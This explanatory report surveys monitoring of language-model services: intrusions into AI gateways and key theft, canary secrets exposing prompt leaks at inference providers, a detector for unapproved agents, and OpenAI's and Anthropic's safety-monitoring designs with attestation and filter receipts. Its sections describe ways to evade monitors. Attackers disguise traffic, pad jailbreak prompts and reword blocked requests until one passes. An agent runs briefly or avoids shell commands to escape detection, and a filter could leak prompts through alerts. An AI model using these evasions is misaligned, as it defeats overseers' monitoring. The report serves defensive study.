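| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The first column gives the lowest result from any of the attacks. The second averages six tests, and for each test Zaro left one kind of attack out of the training data. XGBoost was as robust as the random forest but caught about half as many unfamiliar attacks. Zaro suggests that the two tree-based models resisted changes because they relied partly on the server's replies, which the simulated attackers couldn't alter. Zaro did not test this explanation.

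Combining data from independent sources offers better protection than taking several measurements of the same connection. An attacker who runs both the malware and its server can alter the handshake, message sizes and timing together. A record of which program opened the connection, or which files that program read, comes from outside the connection, so the attacker may have to disguise it separately.

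### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments on disguises used attacks on language models. The closest is *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026), which tested network sensors on traffic between agents and their MCP tools. One version of the traffic had irregular timing, to imitate malware that avoids regular callbacks.

Attackers who disguise their traffic still face constraints on sending data. Disguise is slow or resource-intensive for someone stealing a model's weights, but easy for someone who steals one access key or pads a jailbreak prompt with harmless text.

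The reply is harder for an attacker to control than the request because the provider's servers generate it. The attacker can still influence its length by asking for a short or detailed answer, and padding by the provider removes some of the evidence for both attackers and ordinary users. A misuse detector would therefore need to be tested against changes to the request and the reply together. The command-traffic study suggests that testing against changes to only one could make the detector look much stronger than it is.

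In the MCP test, sensors without decryption had only handshakes, addresses, ports and flow measurements. Sensors behind a decrypting proxy could read the names of tool operations and the terminal commands, database queries and file paths sent with them. An attacker would have to disguise this content as well to avoid a detector there.

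## Where the encryption ends: attacked gateways and leaking inference providers

A detector that reads decrypted text is harder to fool, but the machine that decrypts the text is also worth attacking. In August 2026, Microsoft described how intruders took over a company's AI gateway, and in November researchers found prompts leaking from companies that run models for others.

### What a gateway holds

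Like a decrypting proxy, an AI gateway ends the TLS connection from a company's application and opens another to the model provider. In between, it checks who sent the prompt, applies any filters (such as one that blocks suspected prompt injections), and attaches the company's key for that provider. Some content may stay unreadable after TLS is removed, because some applications encrypt prompts separately and some providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted blocks.

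The applications don't need the provider's key, because the gateway can give each team a virtual key that works only there. The company can then limit one team's spending or cancel its key without affecting the others. This keeps the real keys off staff laptops but collects them in one place. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that a single proxy running LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini. The proxy may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools. A gateway may handle the whole company's traffic, so an intruder who took it over could get much more than from ShieldNet's proxy, which handles the traffic of one agent's machine.

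Many AI services are also easy to reach from outside. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and that only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the others may check keys in another way, so these figures don't show how many endpoints an attacker could use.

### How intruders took over a LiteLLM gateway

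*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes three intrusions that Microsoft investigated. One victim ran a LiteLLM gateway. Another ran RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to use in its answers, and the third ran Kestra, which automates workflows.

The intruders probably entered the gateway through a function for testing local MCP tools. The gateway runs these tools as programs on its own machine, and a flaw in the test function let users run other commands. The function required a login, but a second flaw, in the web framework Starlette, could let an outsider bypass the login.

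The intruders first copied the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These can include provider keys, the gateway's master key and its database login. The attack code had three tools for sending the data out, in case one was missing or a firewall blocked it. The intruders later used the database login to copy the gateway's records of models and virtual keys. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' miners and added an SSH key so they could return.

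Microsoft does not report that the attackers copied any prompts, but they probably could have, because they were running commands from the process that handled the decrypted text.

Nor does Microsoft say which alert came first. It describes the earliest useful lead as the gateway process starting shells, download tools and short Python programs, which normal routing of requests doesn't require. Later stages left further signs:

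| Activity | Signs on the machine | Signs on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing keys | Commands that read the gateway's environment variables | Uploads to the attackers' servers |
| Installing malware | A new program in a temporary folder, disguised as Python | A download from a bare IP address |
| Copying the database | Python code that opens the tables of models and virtual keys | Small encoded pieces of data sent to an unfamiliar domain |
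| Preparing to mine | A change to low-level processor settings, and deletion of rival miners' scheduled tasks | None specific to this stage |
| Keeping access | A new SSH key, hidden files and files locked against changes | Regular callbacks |

TLS doesn't hide the signs on the machine, and a network monitor can see most of the others without decryption because they concern destinations and timing. A gateway normally contacts a short list of model providers and internal services, so an unfamiliar destination is more suspicious there than on an employee's laptop. The intruders used sslip.io, which provides a domain name for any IP address, to get some of their traffic past domain reputation checks.

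Microsoft published search queries for similar intrusions but gave no recall or false positive rates. Several match file names or domains from these attacks, which the next attacker can change. The query for a gateway that starts shells or Python is more general. It also requires suspicious text in the command, such as the location of the environment variables, which should reduce false alarms from gateways that legitimately start local MCP tools.

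### Key theft from RAGFlow and Kestra

In the RAGFlow intrusion, there was a network signal several days before the attackers ran any code. The server fetched a web address the attackers had supplied, from a service that security testers use to check whether a target will make outside connections. The server used its own web client and started no new process, so a rule for detecting unexpected shells would have missed the request.

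The attackers then modified RAGFlow to send them every provider key a user entered. The modified code loaded each time RAGFlow started and hid its own errors, so the software kept working even if a theft failed. A company that replaced its keys without removing this code would have sent the attackers the new keys too.

At the third victim, the attackers probably bypassed Kestra's login and created a workflow that ran their commands. They read the settings of other containers on the same machine, which can include passwords and cloud keys. They also started a cryptocurrency miner. It used port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, so a firewall that checked only port numbers would probably have let its traffic through.

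### Protecting the gateway

Microsoft advises companies to protect a gateway as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets. They should install updates promptly, require a login for every interface and keep the management pages off the public internet. Provider keys belong in a dedicated secret store rather than in environment variables, where the LiteLLM intruders found them. Each team should have its own virtual key with a spending limit.

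Spending limits are useful because thieves can try a stolen key faster than a person can respond to an alert. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six cloud machines that stole 53 fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys from decoy servers over six days and tried each key on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it.

Microsoft also recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the gateway needs, and sending the permitted traffic through either a firewall that filters by domain name or an inspecting proxy. The firewall can work without reading the prompts. A proxy that decrypts them could catch more, but it would also have access to everyone's text, so it would need the same protection as the gateway.

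An allow-list would have blocked traffic to the unfamiliar destinations in the LiteLLM case. It would do less against an intruder who sent stolen data through a permitted service, as the malicious email tool postmark-mcp did.

### Secrets planted in prompts

The fake AWS keys on the decoy servers were canaries, credentials that give access to nothing valuable but alert their owner when someone uses them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore's team at the security company Dragos planted canaries in two million prompts to investigate what happens to prompts after a provider decrypts them. The team found evidence of breaches at three providers.

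Many applications reach models through an aggregator, which offers many providers' models through one interface. OpenRouter, one of the largest, advertises more than 600 models hosted by over 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). The aggregator decrypts each request and sends it over a new TLS connection to a provider, which may forward it to another company. Every company on this route can read the prompt.

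Customers can ask for zero data retention, meaning the provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. But customers can't tell from the traffic whether the provider complies, because the request and the answer look the same whether the provider deletes the text or sells a copy. Any theft of the text may happen weeks later, on a network the customer can't monitor.

A canary works because the thief has to contact its owner's systems to use it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes four types: an AWS key for an empty account, an SSH password, a unique web address and a reference to a private code repository. The researchers put each secret in only one prompt, sent that prompt to only one provider, and controlled the systems where anyone would try to use the secret. If someone tried one, the researchers could look up which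 prompt had contained it and which provider had received that prompt.

The campaign ran from July to November. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that none of the three breached providers knew they had been breached until the researchers told them. At one, someone had taken every request the researchers sent during a few short periods and tested some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* that the earliest breach began in mid-July.

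The researchers also found leaks that involved no break-in. On one unnamed marketplace, requests went to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller could turn on logging and keep the prompts. The resellers they traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the planted passwords one at a time.

### What a canary alarm means

Nobody is likely to guess a long random key planted in a prompt, so an attempt to use it is close to proof that someone read the prompt or a copy of it. A visit to a planted web address is weaker evidence of theft, because an automated system may have opened the link. In one case, a Chinese AI lab's systems visited the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention.

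MiniMax, a Chinese lab, said in an explanation published on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to those addresses. Even if this is right, the monitoring handled requests that were supposed to have zero retention, and a private address can itself be a secret. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that large US providers also visited addresses after receiving a request.

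An alarm also may not show which company leaked the prompt. Researchers who send a secret to one provider know where the prompt went first, but that provider may have forwarded it to another company. To find the source, they would need to compare alarms from several routes or ask the companies involved.

Some thieves will never trigger a canary. Someone who wants prompts as training data, or who reads them for business secrets, has no reason to test the passwords. Suppose an intruder copies a share c of a provider's prompts and tests a share t of the keys in them. If k independent prompts contain a canary key, the chance of at least one alarm is

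1 − (1 − ct)^k

If the intruder copies 1% of prompts and tests every key, 300 canaries give a 95% chance of an alarm. If the intruder tests only one key in ten, the same chance requires about 3,000. The chance also depends on when the canaries are sent. At the provider where someone took every request during a few short periods, a customer whose canaries all fell outside those periods would have had no alarm.

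### How prompts escaped

Ordinary traffic monitoring could easily miss a leak like the one Together AI disclosed. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected prompts for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July. It stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One of Together AI's coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code. An outsider used the credential to download the prompts, which included five decoys that security researchers had planted. The outsider also tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

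TLS could have worked correctly throughout, and a customer's network monitor would have recorded only normal requests to a model. The outsider downloaded the prompts from Hugging Face, so the download may never have crossed Together AI's network either.

Rašić argues that the leaks were not a security breach, because providers had broken their promises about customers' data. That fits resellers who keep logs, but not Together AI's case, in which an outsider used a leaked credential.

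An intruder on a provider's server can read prompts as they arrive, even if the provider stores nothing. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacker who ran code on one of its inference servers in November and could have observed users' requests, including those in its confidential mode. Protected hardware is meant to prevent this, but it has to be switched on. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the breached server at another provider, Phala, was running in a developer bypass mode.

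People may not know which company handles their text. Intruders who breached the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion's AI assistant, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Users who trusted Notion with those chats were also relying on Fireworks AI to protect them.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and the rest lost the status as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of confirmed leaks. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no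 breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run its own checks continuously. This should make it harder for a provider to behave well only during an audit, as long as the provider can't tell test prompts from real ones. OpenRouter is also investigating whether providers forward requests to other companies, and will require validation before restoring an endpoint's zero-retention status.

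Customers can restrict their OpenRouter requests to zero-retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training is not enough, because a provider can store prompts without training on them. Dragos recommends choosing providers directly and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Sending sensitive requests straight to the company that runs the model means fewer companies can read them, although that company may still suffer a breach. Customers can also keep real passwords out of their prompts and plant their own canaries.

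### Finding agents that bypass the gateway

A company can apply these precautions only to software it knows about. An employee can install an agent that contacts an aggregator without going through the company's gateway. Such software may be common among developers. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

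Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to look for unapproved agents on Windows machines. Every hour, it checks which programs are connected to a known language-model service and whether those programs also run shell commands. It combines this with evidence from configuration files, installed software and Windows' history of which programs have run. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for language-model services.

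The detector identifies a service by finding the connection's IP address in the machine's DNS cache, a temporary list of recently used names and addresses. This works even with encrypted DNS when Windows resolves the name, because the cached answer is readable on the machine. The detector can also recognise addresses that belong to only one provider.

The evidence on the machine complements what a network monitor can record:

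| Situation | Network monitor | Agent Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Several programs use one laptop | Can't tell which program opened a connection | Links the connection to a program |
| The laptop is outside the office network | Records nothing | Can still run its checks |
| The model runs on the laptop itself | Sees no traffic to a provider | May find installed software or traces of its use |
| The agent uses a relay with an innocuous name | May mistake it for an unrelated service | Can find the relay if a known setting names it |
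| The agent runs inside WSL 2, a Linux system within Windows | Can record the connection | Misses the agent |
| The agent runs briefly between hourly checks | Can record the connection | May miss the agent |

In the test, Agent Detector found all 12 synthetic agents in most of the five repeated runs. It also avoided the false alarms that two simpler rules raised on the agents' benign counterparts. Each scan took about 154 milliseconds, so scanning puts little load on the user's machine.

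Timing was a larger problem. When a provider shares its addresses with unrelated services, the detector can identify the connection only while the provider's name remains in the DNS cache, where it stayed for one to five minutes in the tests. About one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 96% chance of detecting such an agent. However, an agent that ran for five minutes and then deleted itself could easily escape detection.

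An agent can also avoid the shell-command rule by working entirely within its own process, for example by editing files directly. The detector then has to rely on other evidence, such as configuration files. It reads these files only in the user's profile, so it misses MCP servers that a developer has set up inside a project.

Agent Detector intrudes less on staff privacy than a gateway does because it never reads prompts or answers. It also doesn't block anything. It only notifies the user of any agent it detects and requires them to confirm that they have seen the message. However, it collects much less information about what an agent is doing, so it can find an unapproved agent but can't detect whether someone has hijacked that agent or whether the provider leaks its prompts. It also runs with the highest level of access on the machine, so an attacker who took control of it could do far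 more than read its reports.

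## Running the safety check inside the encrypted boundary: OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

A provider can delete each prompt as soon as it has answered it, which limits leaks like those the canaries exposed. But it then can't compare that prompt with later requests, and some attacks can be detected only by comparing requests. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

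### Misuse spread over many requests

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might have good reasons to ask any of these questions, so a filter that examines each one separately has little basis for telling an attacker from an administrator.

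Weak clues can add up, though. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to only about 1 in 5,000. If each further question is an independent clue, it doubles the odds again, so the chance is about 9% after ten questions and 77% after fifteen. Real clues overlap and would add up more slowly, but a filter that keeps no record of earlier questions can't combine them at all, so its estimate would stay at about 1 in 5,000.

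Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of a company's credentials, which is hard to notice without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. An attacker can also reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Copying a model through thousands of accounts is similarly hard to detect, since each account may look harmless on its own.

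Many customers nevertheless forbid the provider to keep their text. Banks, law firms and drug companies told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see some of their information. If a provider kept their text, they would also have to tell their own customers that a new company stores data, and update contracts.

Stored text can also end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs during a copyright suit by The New York Times, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never stored their data.

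### From a request to an alert

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes PSP as an addition to the automated filters that already examine each request from ZDR customers. PSP needs a record of earlier requests, which stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option under which it would store the record, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

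Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's setup guide, says that either a safety classifier or a sampling rule can select an exchange for storage. The system then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the location of each record, but no copy of the record itself.

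Automated systems then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff do not get access to the text, even after an alert.

The customer can investigate using its own records. It can also choose to share relevant information with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or support an investigation.

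This design is more private than storing every exchange, but it may miss attacks made up of harmless-looking requests. If an attack consists of ten requests and the system keeps a random 1% of exchanges, the chance that it keeps at least two of the ten is about 0.4%. At a 10% sampling rate, the chance is 26%. The classifier may also refer some of the requests, so the result depends on how often it does so. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sampling rate, the classifier's referral rate, or the recall or false positive rate of the whole system. If an attacker waits more than 30 days between steps, the record of one step could also expire before the next.

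The announcement lists coordination between accounts among the risks that PSP should address. It doesn't explain whether the system can compare text held by different customers, which might be necessary to detect an attacker using keys stolen from several companies.

The promise that staff won't read the text has an exception for images of child sexual abuse. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so it scans uploaded images and files and keeps any suspicious image for a person to review, even for ZDR customers. If the scan flags an innocent image, such as a medical photograph, someone at OpenAI may see it.

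Other data can persist too. According to OpenAI's API documentation, prompt caching may keep an encrypted form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it. If a model calls a remote MCP server, the server's operator applies its own retention policy to the data it receives.

### How Anthropic's policy differs

Anthropic started with the opposite policy in June 2026, when it made 30-day retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5, even for companies whose contracts promised ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the six models under this rule in November, from Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 to version 5.2 of each. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

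Automated systems review this data by default. According to *Comparing*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers can read it through a logged process.

Anthropic has all the exchanges on its own servers, so it can re-examine earlier requests after discovering a new kind of attack. OpenAI can't do this for exchanges that PSP never selected for storage. But Anthropic's approach leaves far more text for an intruder to steal or a court to demand.

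The rule also deterred customers. *Comparing* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests of the model because that would have exposed its private test questions. Axios quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly harmful to its business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

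Anthropic then softened the rule. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which can store the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

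OpenAI, for its part, keeps more data than its August announcement might suggest. Its API retains abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and customers need approval for ZDR. For particular customers and models, OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR after giving written notice and use one of two stricter arrangements, listed here as Private Retention and Safety Retention:

| Arrangement | Where content is kept | Access by the provider's staff |
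|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | None, apart from suspected child-abuse images |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Only where the law requires it, and for suspected child-abuse images |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | Staff may read content that classifiers flag |
| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | Anthropic's servers | Approved reviewers may read flagged content |
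| Anthropic, EFS | Customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | Not required, if the customer chooses fully automated review |

The two companies' policies had therefore become more similar by the end of the year. Both wanted a record that lasts longer than one request, and both offered to let some customers hold it.

PSP's rollout was also further along than that of EFS. Convective reports that OpenAI began rolling PSP out to API customers in phases on 22 September. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed both PSP arrangements and referred to a technical white paper, but it didn't give the number of customers using them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported EFS on 1 September, but in late November Anthropic's help page still described it as a system that would roll out in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible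 customers could use Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Neither company offered these protections for ordinary consumer accounts.

### Who can unlock the records

*Comparing* objects that when a company promises its employees can't read customers' text, the promise doesn't cover its systems. Some program has to decrypt the records to look for misuse, wherever they are stored.

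A separate OpenAI product that lets companies manage their own encryption keys shows how this can work. OpenAI creates a data key to encrypt the customer's content, then has the customer's key service encrypt, or wrap, the data key with a second key that OpenAI never sees. OpenAI can store the wrapped data key safely because nobody can use it without the customer's service. To read the content later, OpenAI's software has the service unwrap the data key, then decrypts the content itself.

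If PSP uses a similar method, a thief who copied the encrypted records would also need access to the customer's key service to read them. The customer could log each request to unwrap a key and could withdraw permission, though withdrawing it would also stop the safety review. As long as the permission stands, OpenAI's software can decrypt the records, so the customer has to trust that the software does only what OpenAI describes and that nobody inside or outside the company has altered it.

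### Checking the machine before sending a prompt

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can replace some of this trust with a technical check. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement or API documentation whether PSP runs in one. If it does, customers would benefit most from being able to verify that themselves.

In a typical design, the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that stay inside the chip. The provider's administrators can start or stop the program, but if they copy its memory, they get only encrypted data. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code.

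Before sending a prompt, the client sends the protected machine a new random number. The program inside creates a key pair for TLS, and the hardware signs a statement:

attestation = signature on (hash of the code, hash of the TLS public key, client's random number)

The client uses the chip manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from genuine hardware. It compares the code's hash with the hash of a version it trusts, and checks the random number to confirm that the attestation is not an old one. Finally, it checks that the TLS key in the attestation is the one its connection uses. Otherwise, an operator could show the client an attestation from a protected machine but end the connection on an ordinary machine.

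If everything matches, the TLS connection ends inside the protected machine. A decrypting proxy along the way would have to use a different key, and the client would refuse the connection. This blocks both attackers and a company's own inspecting proxy, so any detector that needs the text has to run inside the protected machine or on the client.

Large services often end TLS earlier. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company uses Cloudflare for requests to its US and European regional addresses so that decryption happens in the chosen region. To keep Cloudflare from reading a prompt, the client would have to encrypt it a second time, with a key belonging to the protected machine.

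Protected hardware also slows a service down, mainly because the system must encrypt data whenever it moves between protected chips. For a language model, this delay is usually small compared with the time spent generating the answer. A prompt of 2,000 tokens is only about 8 kilobytes of text, and the model's weights can stay in the graphics processor's memory between requests. The delay is proportionally larger for small models and short answers, which take less computation. Running a second model as a safety reviewer takes computing time with or without protected hardware.

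Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. A program with a bug could send prompts to the wrong place and still have the expected hash. Flaws in the hardware could expose the memory or the signing key. The protected machine also has to communicate over an ordinary network, so an eavesdropper can still measure packet sizes and timing, as in Whisper Leak.

Updates cause a more routine problem, because every new version of the software has a new hash and a provider may release several in a week. A customer that approves each one by hand may fall behind, but if it automatically accepts anything the provider signs, it is trusting the provider again. A public log of every approved version would be a useful compromise, because the customer could accept updates automatically and an auditor could later examine any version that had run.

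The breaches at NEAR AI and Phala, which sell private inference (access to models inside protected hardware), show how much security depends on how providers run their systems. A client can reject a machine in a developer bypass mode like Phala's only if the attestation reveals the mode and the client's software checks for it. Many customers will rely on the provider's own application for that check.

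### What a signed proof that a filter ran can show

The same hardware can produce a receipt for each safety check:

receipt = signature on (hash of the filter's code, hash of the text, verdict)

If the hardware is sound, the receipt shows that a particular filter read a particular text and returned a particular verdict. This would be useful to a provider that lets a customer run the filter on the customer's own machines, because the customer couldn't simply replace it with one that approves everything. An auditor could also check that the filter had run without reading the text. (The text needs a secret random number added before hashing, since otherwise anyone could confirm a guess such as "Explain photosynthesis to me" by hashing it and comparing the results.)

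A receipt doesn't show that the verdict was right. A filter that labels every request safe can produce valid receipts, and so can a good filter that misses a jailbreak.

Receipts also don't prove that every request went through the filter. An operator could check 900 requests, send another 100 directly to the model, and show an auditor 900 valid receipts. To prevent this, the model's server could refuse any request without a matching receipt, and its own attestation could show that it enforces this rule. Numbering the receipts would help an auditor notice missing receipts, but not requests that were never numbered.

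Proof of which code ran can also help protect privacy, because the customer or an auditor can check what the filter sends out. If PSP had 16 categories of alert and four levels of severity, each alert could take one of 64 values and carry at most six bits. A filter designed to leak prompts would need almost 2,700 alerts to send out a 2,000-character prompt stored at eight bits per character. But a single alert could reveal a great deal if its category were narrow, such as any mention of a planned merger. Privacy therefore depends as much on the categories and the rules for triggering them as on the small size of the signal.

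Providers have a reason to keep those rules secret, because an attacker with a copy of the filter could test prompts against it until one passed. An independent auditor could examine the code in confidence and publish its hash so customers could check that the same version was running, though they would have to trust the auditor's judgement of the code.

### The dispute over private inference

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues against treating safety and privacy as a trade-off, because a provider does not need broad access to users' data to prevent misuse. Encryption, protected hardware and remote attestation could give users strong guarantees about how their data is processed while still supporting safeguards.

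PSP supports part of this argument. It should catch more misuse than filters that keep no record of requests, and it exposes less text to OpenAI's staff than ordinary logs do. But for a ZDR customer, it also creates a record that might not otherwise exist. Convective points out that such a customer may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted exchanges that its own policies must cover. Some of these exchanges were selected by a classifier because they looked risky, so the store could be especially valuable to a thief who also obtained the keys.

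The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is more sceptical of protected hardware in a different setting. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) discusses AI features in encrypted messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. These apps are built on the assumption that only the participants can read a conversation, and end-to-end encryption mathematically guarantees that the company running the app cannot. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a phone, but some need too much computing power for a phone and must run on a company's server.

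At that point, users exchange a guarantee based on mathematics for one that also depends on a chip manufacturer, the server's code and whoever checks the attestation. The other people in the conversation may not have agreed to this. A company that uses OpenAI's API, by contrast, has already chosen to send OpenAI readable prompts, and moving the model and the safety review into protected hardware would reduce OpenAI's access. Adding a server-based AI feature to a private messaging app adds places where messages can leak, so the objection is much stronger for messaging than for PSP.

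Outsiders may find it hard to check OpenAI's description of PSP. *Comparing* noted soon after the announcements that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design, or the exact criteria for calling something unsafe. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers the architecture entirely feasible because security teams have long worked from derived signals, but thinks verification will be difficult. Gogia also says the companies disagree about who holds the evidence: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

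### Correcting false alarms without reading the text

That division of evidence makes mistakes harder to correct. If PSP examined 100,000 groups of related requests in a month, and ten involved real misuse, 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about nine correct alerts and 100 false ones. OpenAI would receive a category and severity for each alert, but no text to help it tell the correct alerts from the false ones. A pharmaceutical company's toxicology research and an attempt to make a poison might produce the same category and severity.

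The customer can read the exchanges and is often better placed than the provider to judge them, because its staff know which projects are legitimate and whether an employee was at work when a request arrived. Anthropic makes the same case for EFS, arguing that a person who examines a flag can confirm misuse and clear false alarms, and that many regulated companies need that person to be their own employee. The arrangement moves some of the privacy loss from the provider to the workplace, because an employer's security team may now read prompts that employees expected nobody to see.

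It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A dishonest company could label all 109 alerts as false alarms, and OpenAI would have no text to check that claim against. OpenAI could ask for evidence, but the company might choose harmless excerpts. An honest law firm might be unable to share the privileged documents that would prove its innocence. OpenAI would then have to rely mainly on the alerts, the account's history and the customer's explanation to decide whether to restrict the account.

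As a last resort, OpenAI can move a customer to Safety Retention and read content that its classifiers flag after the switch. It must notify the customer first. This is fair to honest customers, but it also gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop before OpenAI can read the flagged content.

Customers could help OpenAI improve the detector by reporting whether each alert was correct, without sending any text. If a category produced mostly false alarms, OpenAI could raise that category's threshold. But it wouldn't learn what the harmless requests had in common, so it might have to accept more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms. A second automated reviewer inside the protected environment could read the disputed exchanges and the customer's explanation, then return only a new verdict to keep the text private. However, an attacker could also write a persuasive explanation.

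An auditor could measure some of these errors without access to any customer's data by sending invented cases through test accounts. Some cases would imitate attacks spread over several conversations, and others would imitate legitimate work that looks suspicious. Confirming a false positive rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless cases. These would have to closely resemble real work, because a detector that handles invented toxicology questions well may still misjudge questions from a real laboratory.
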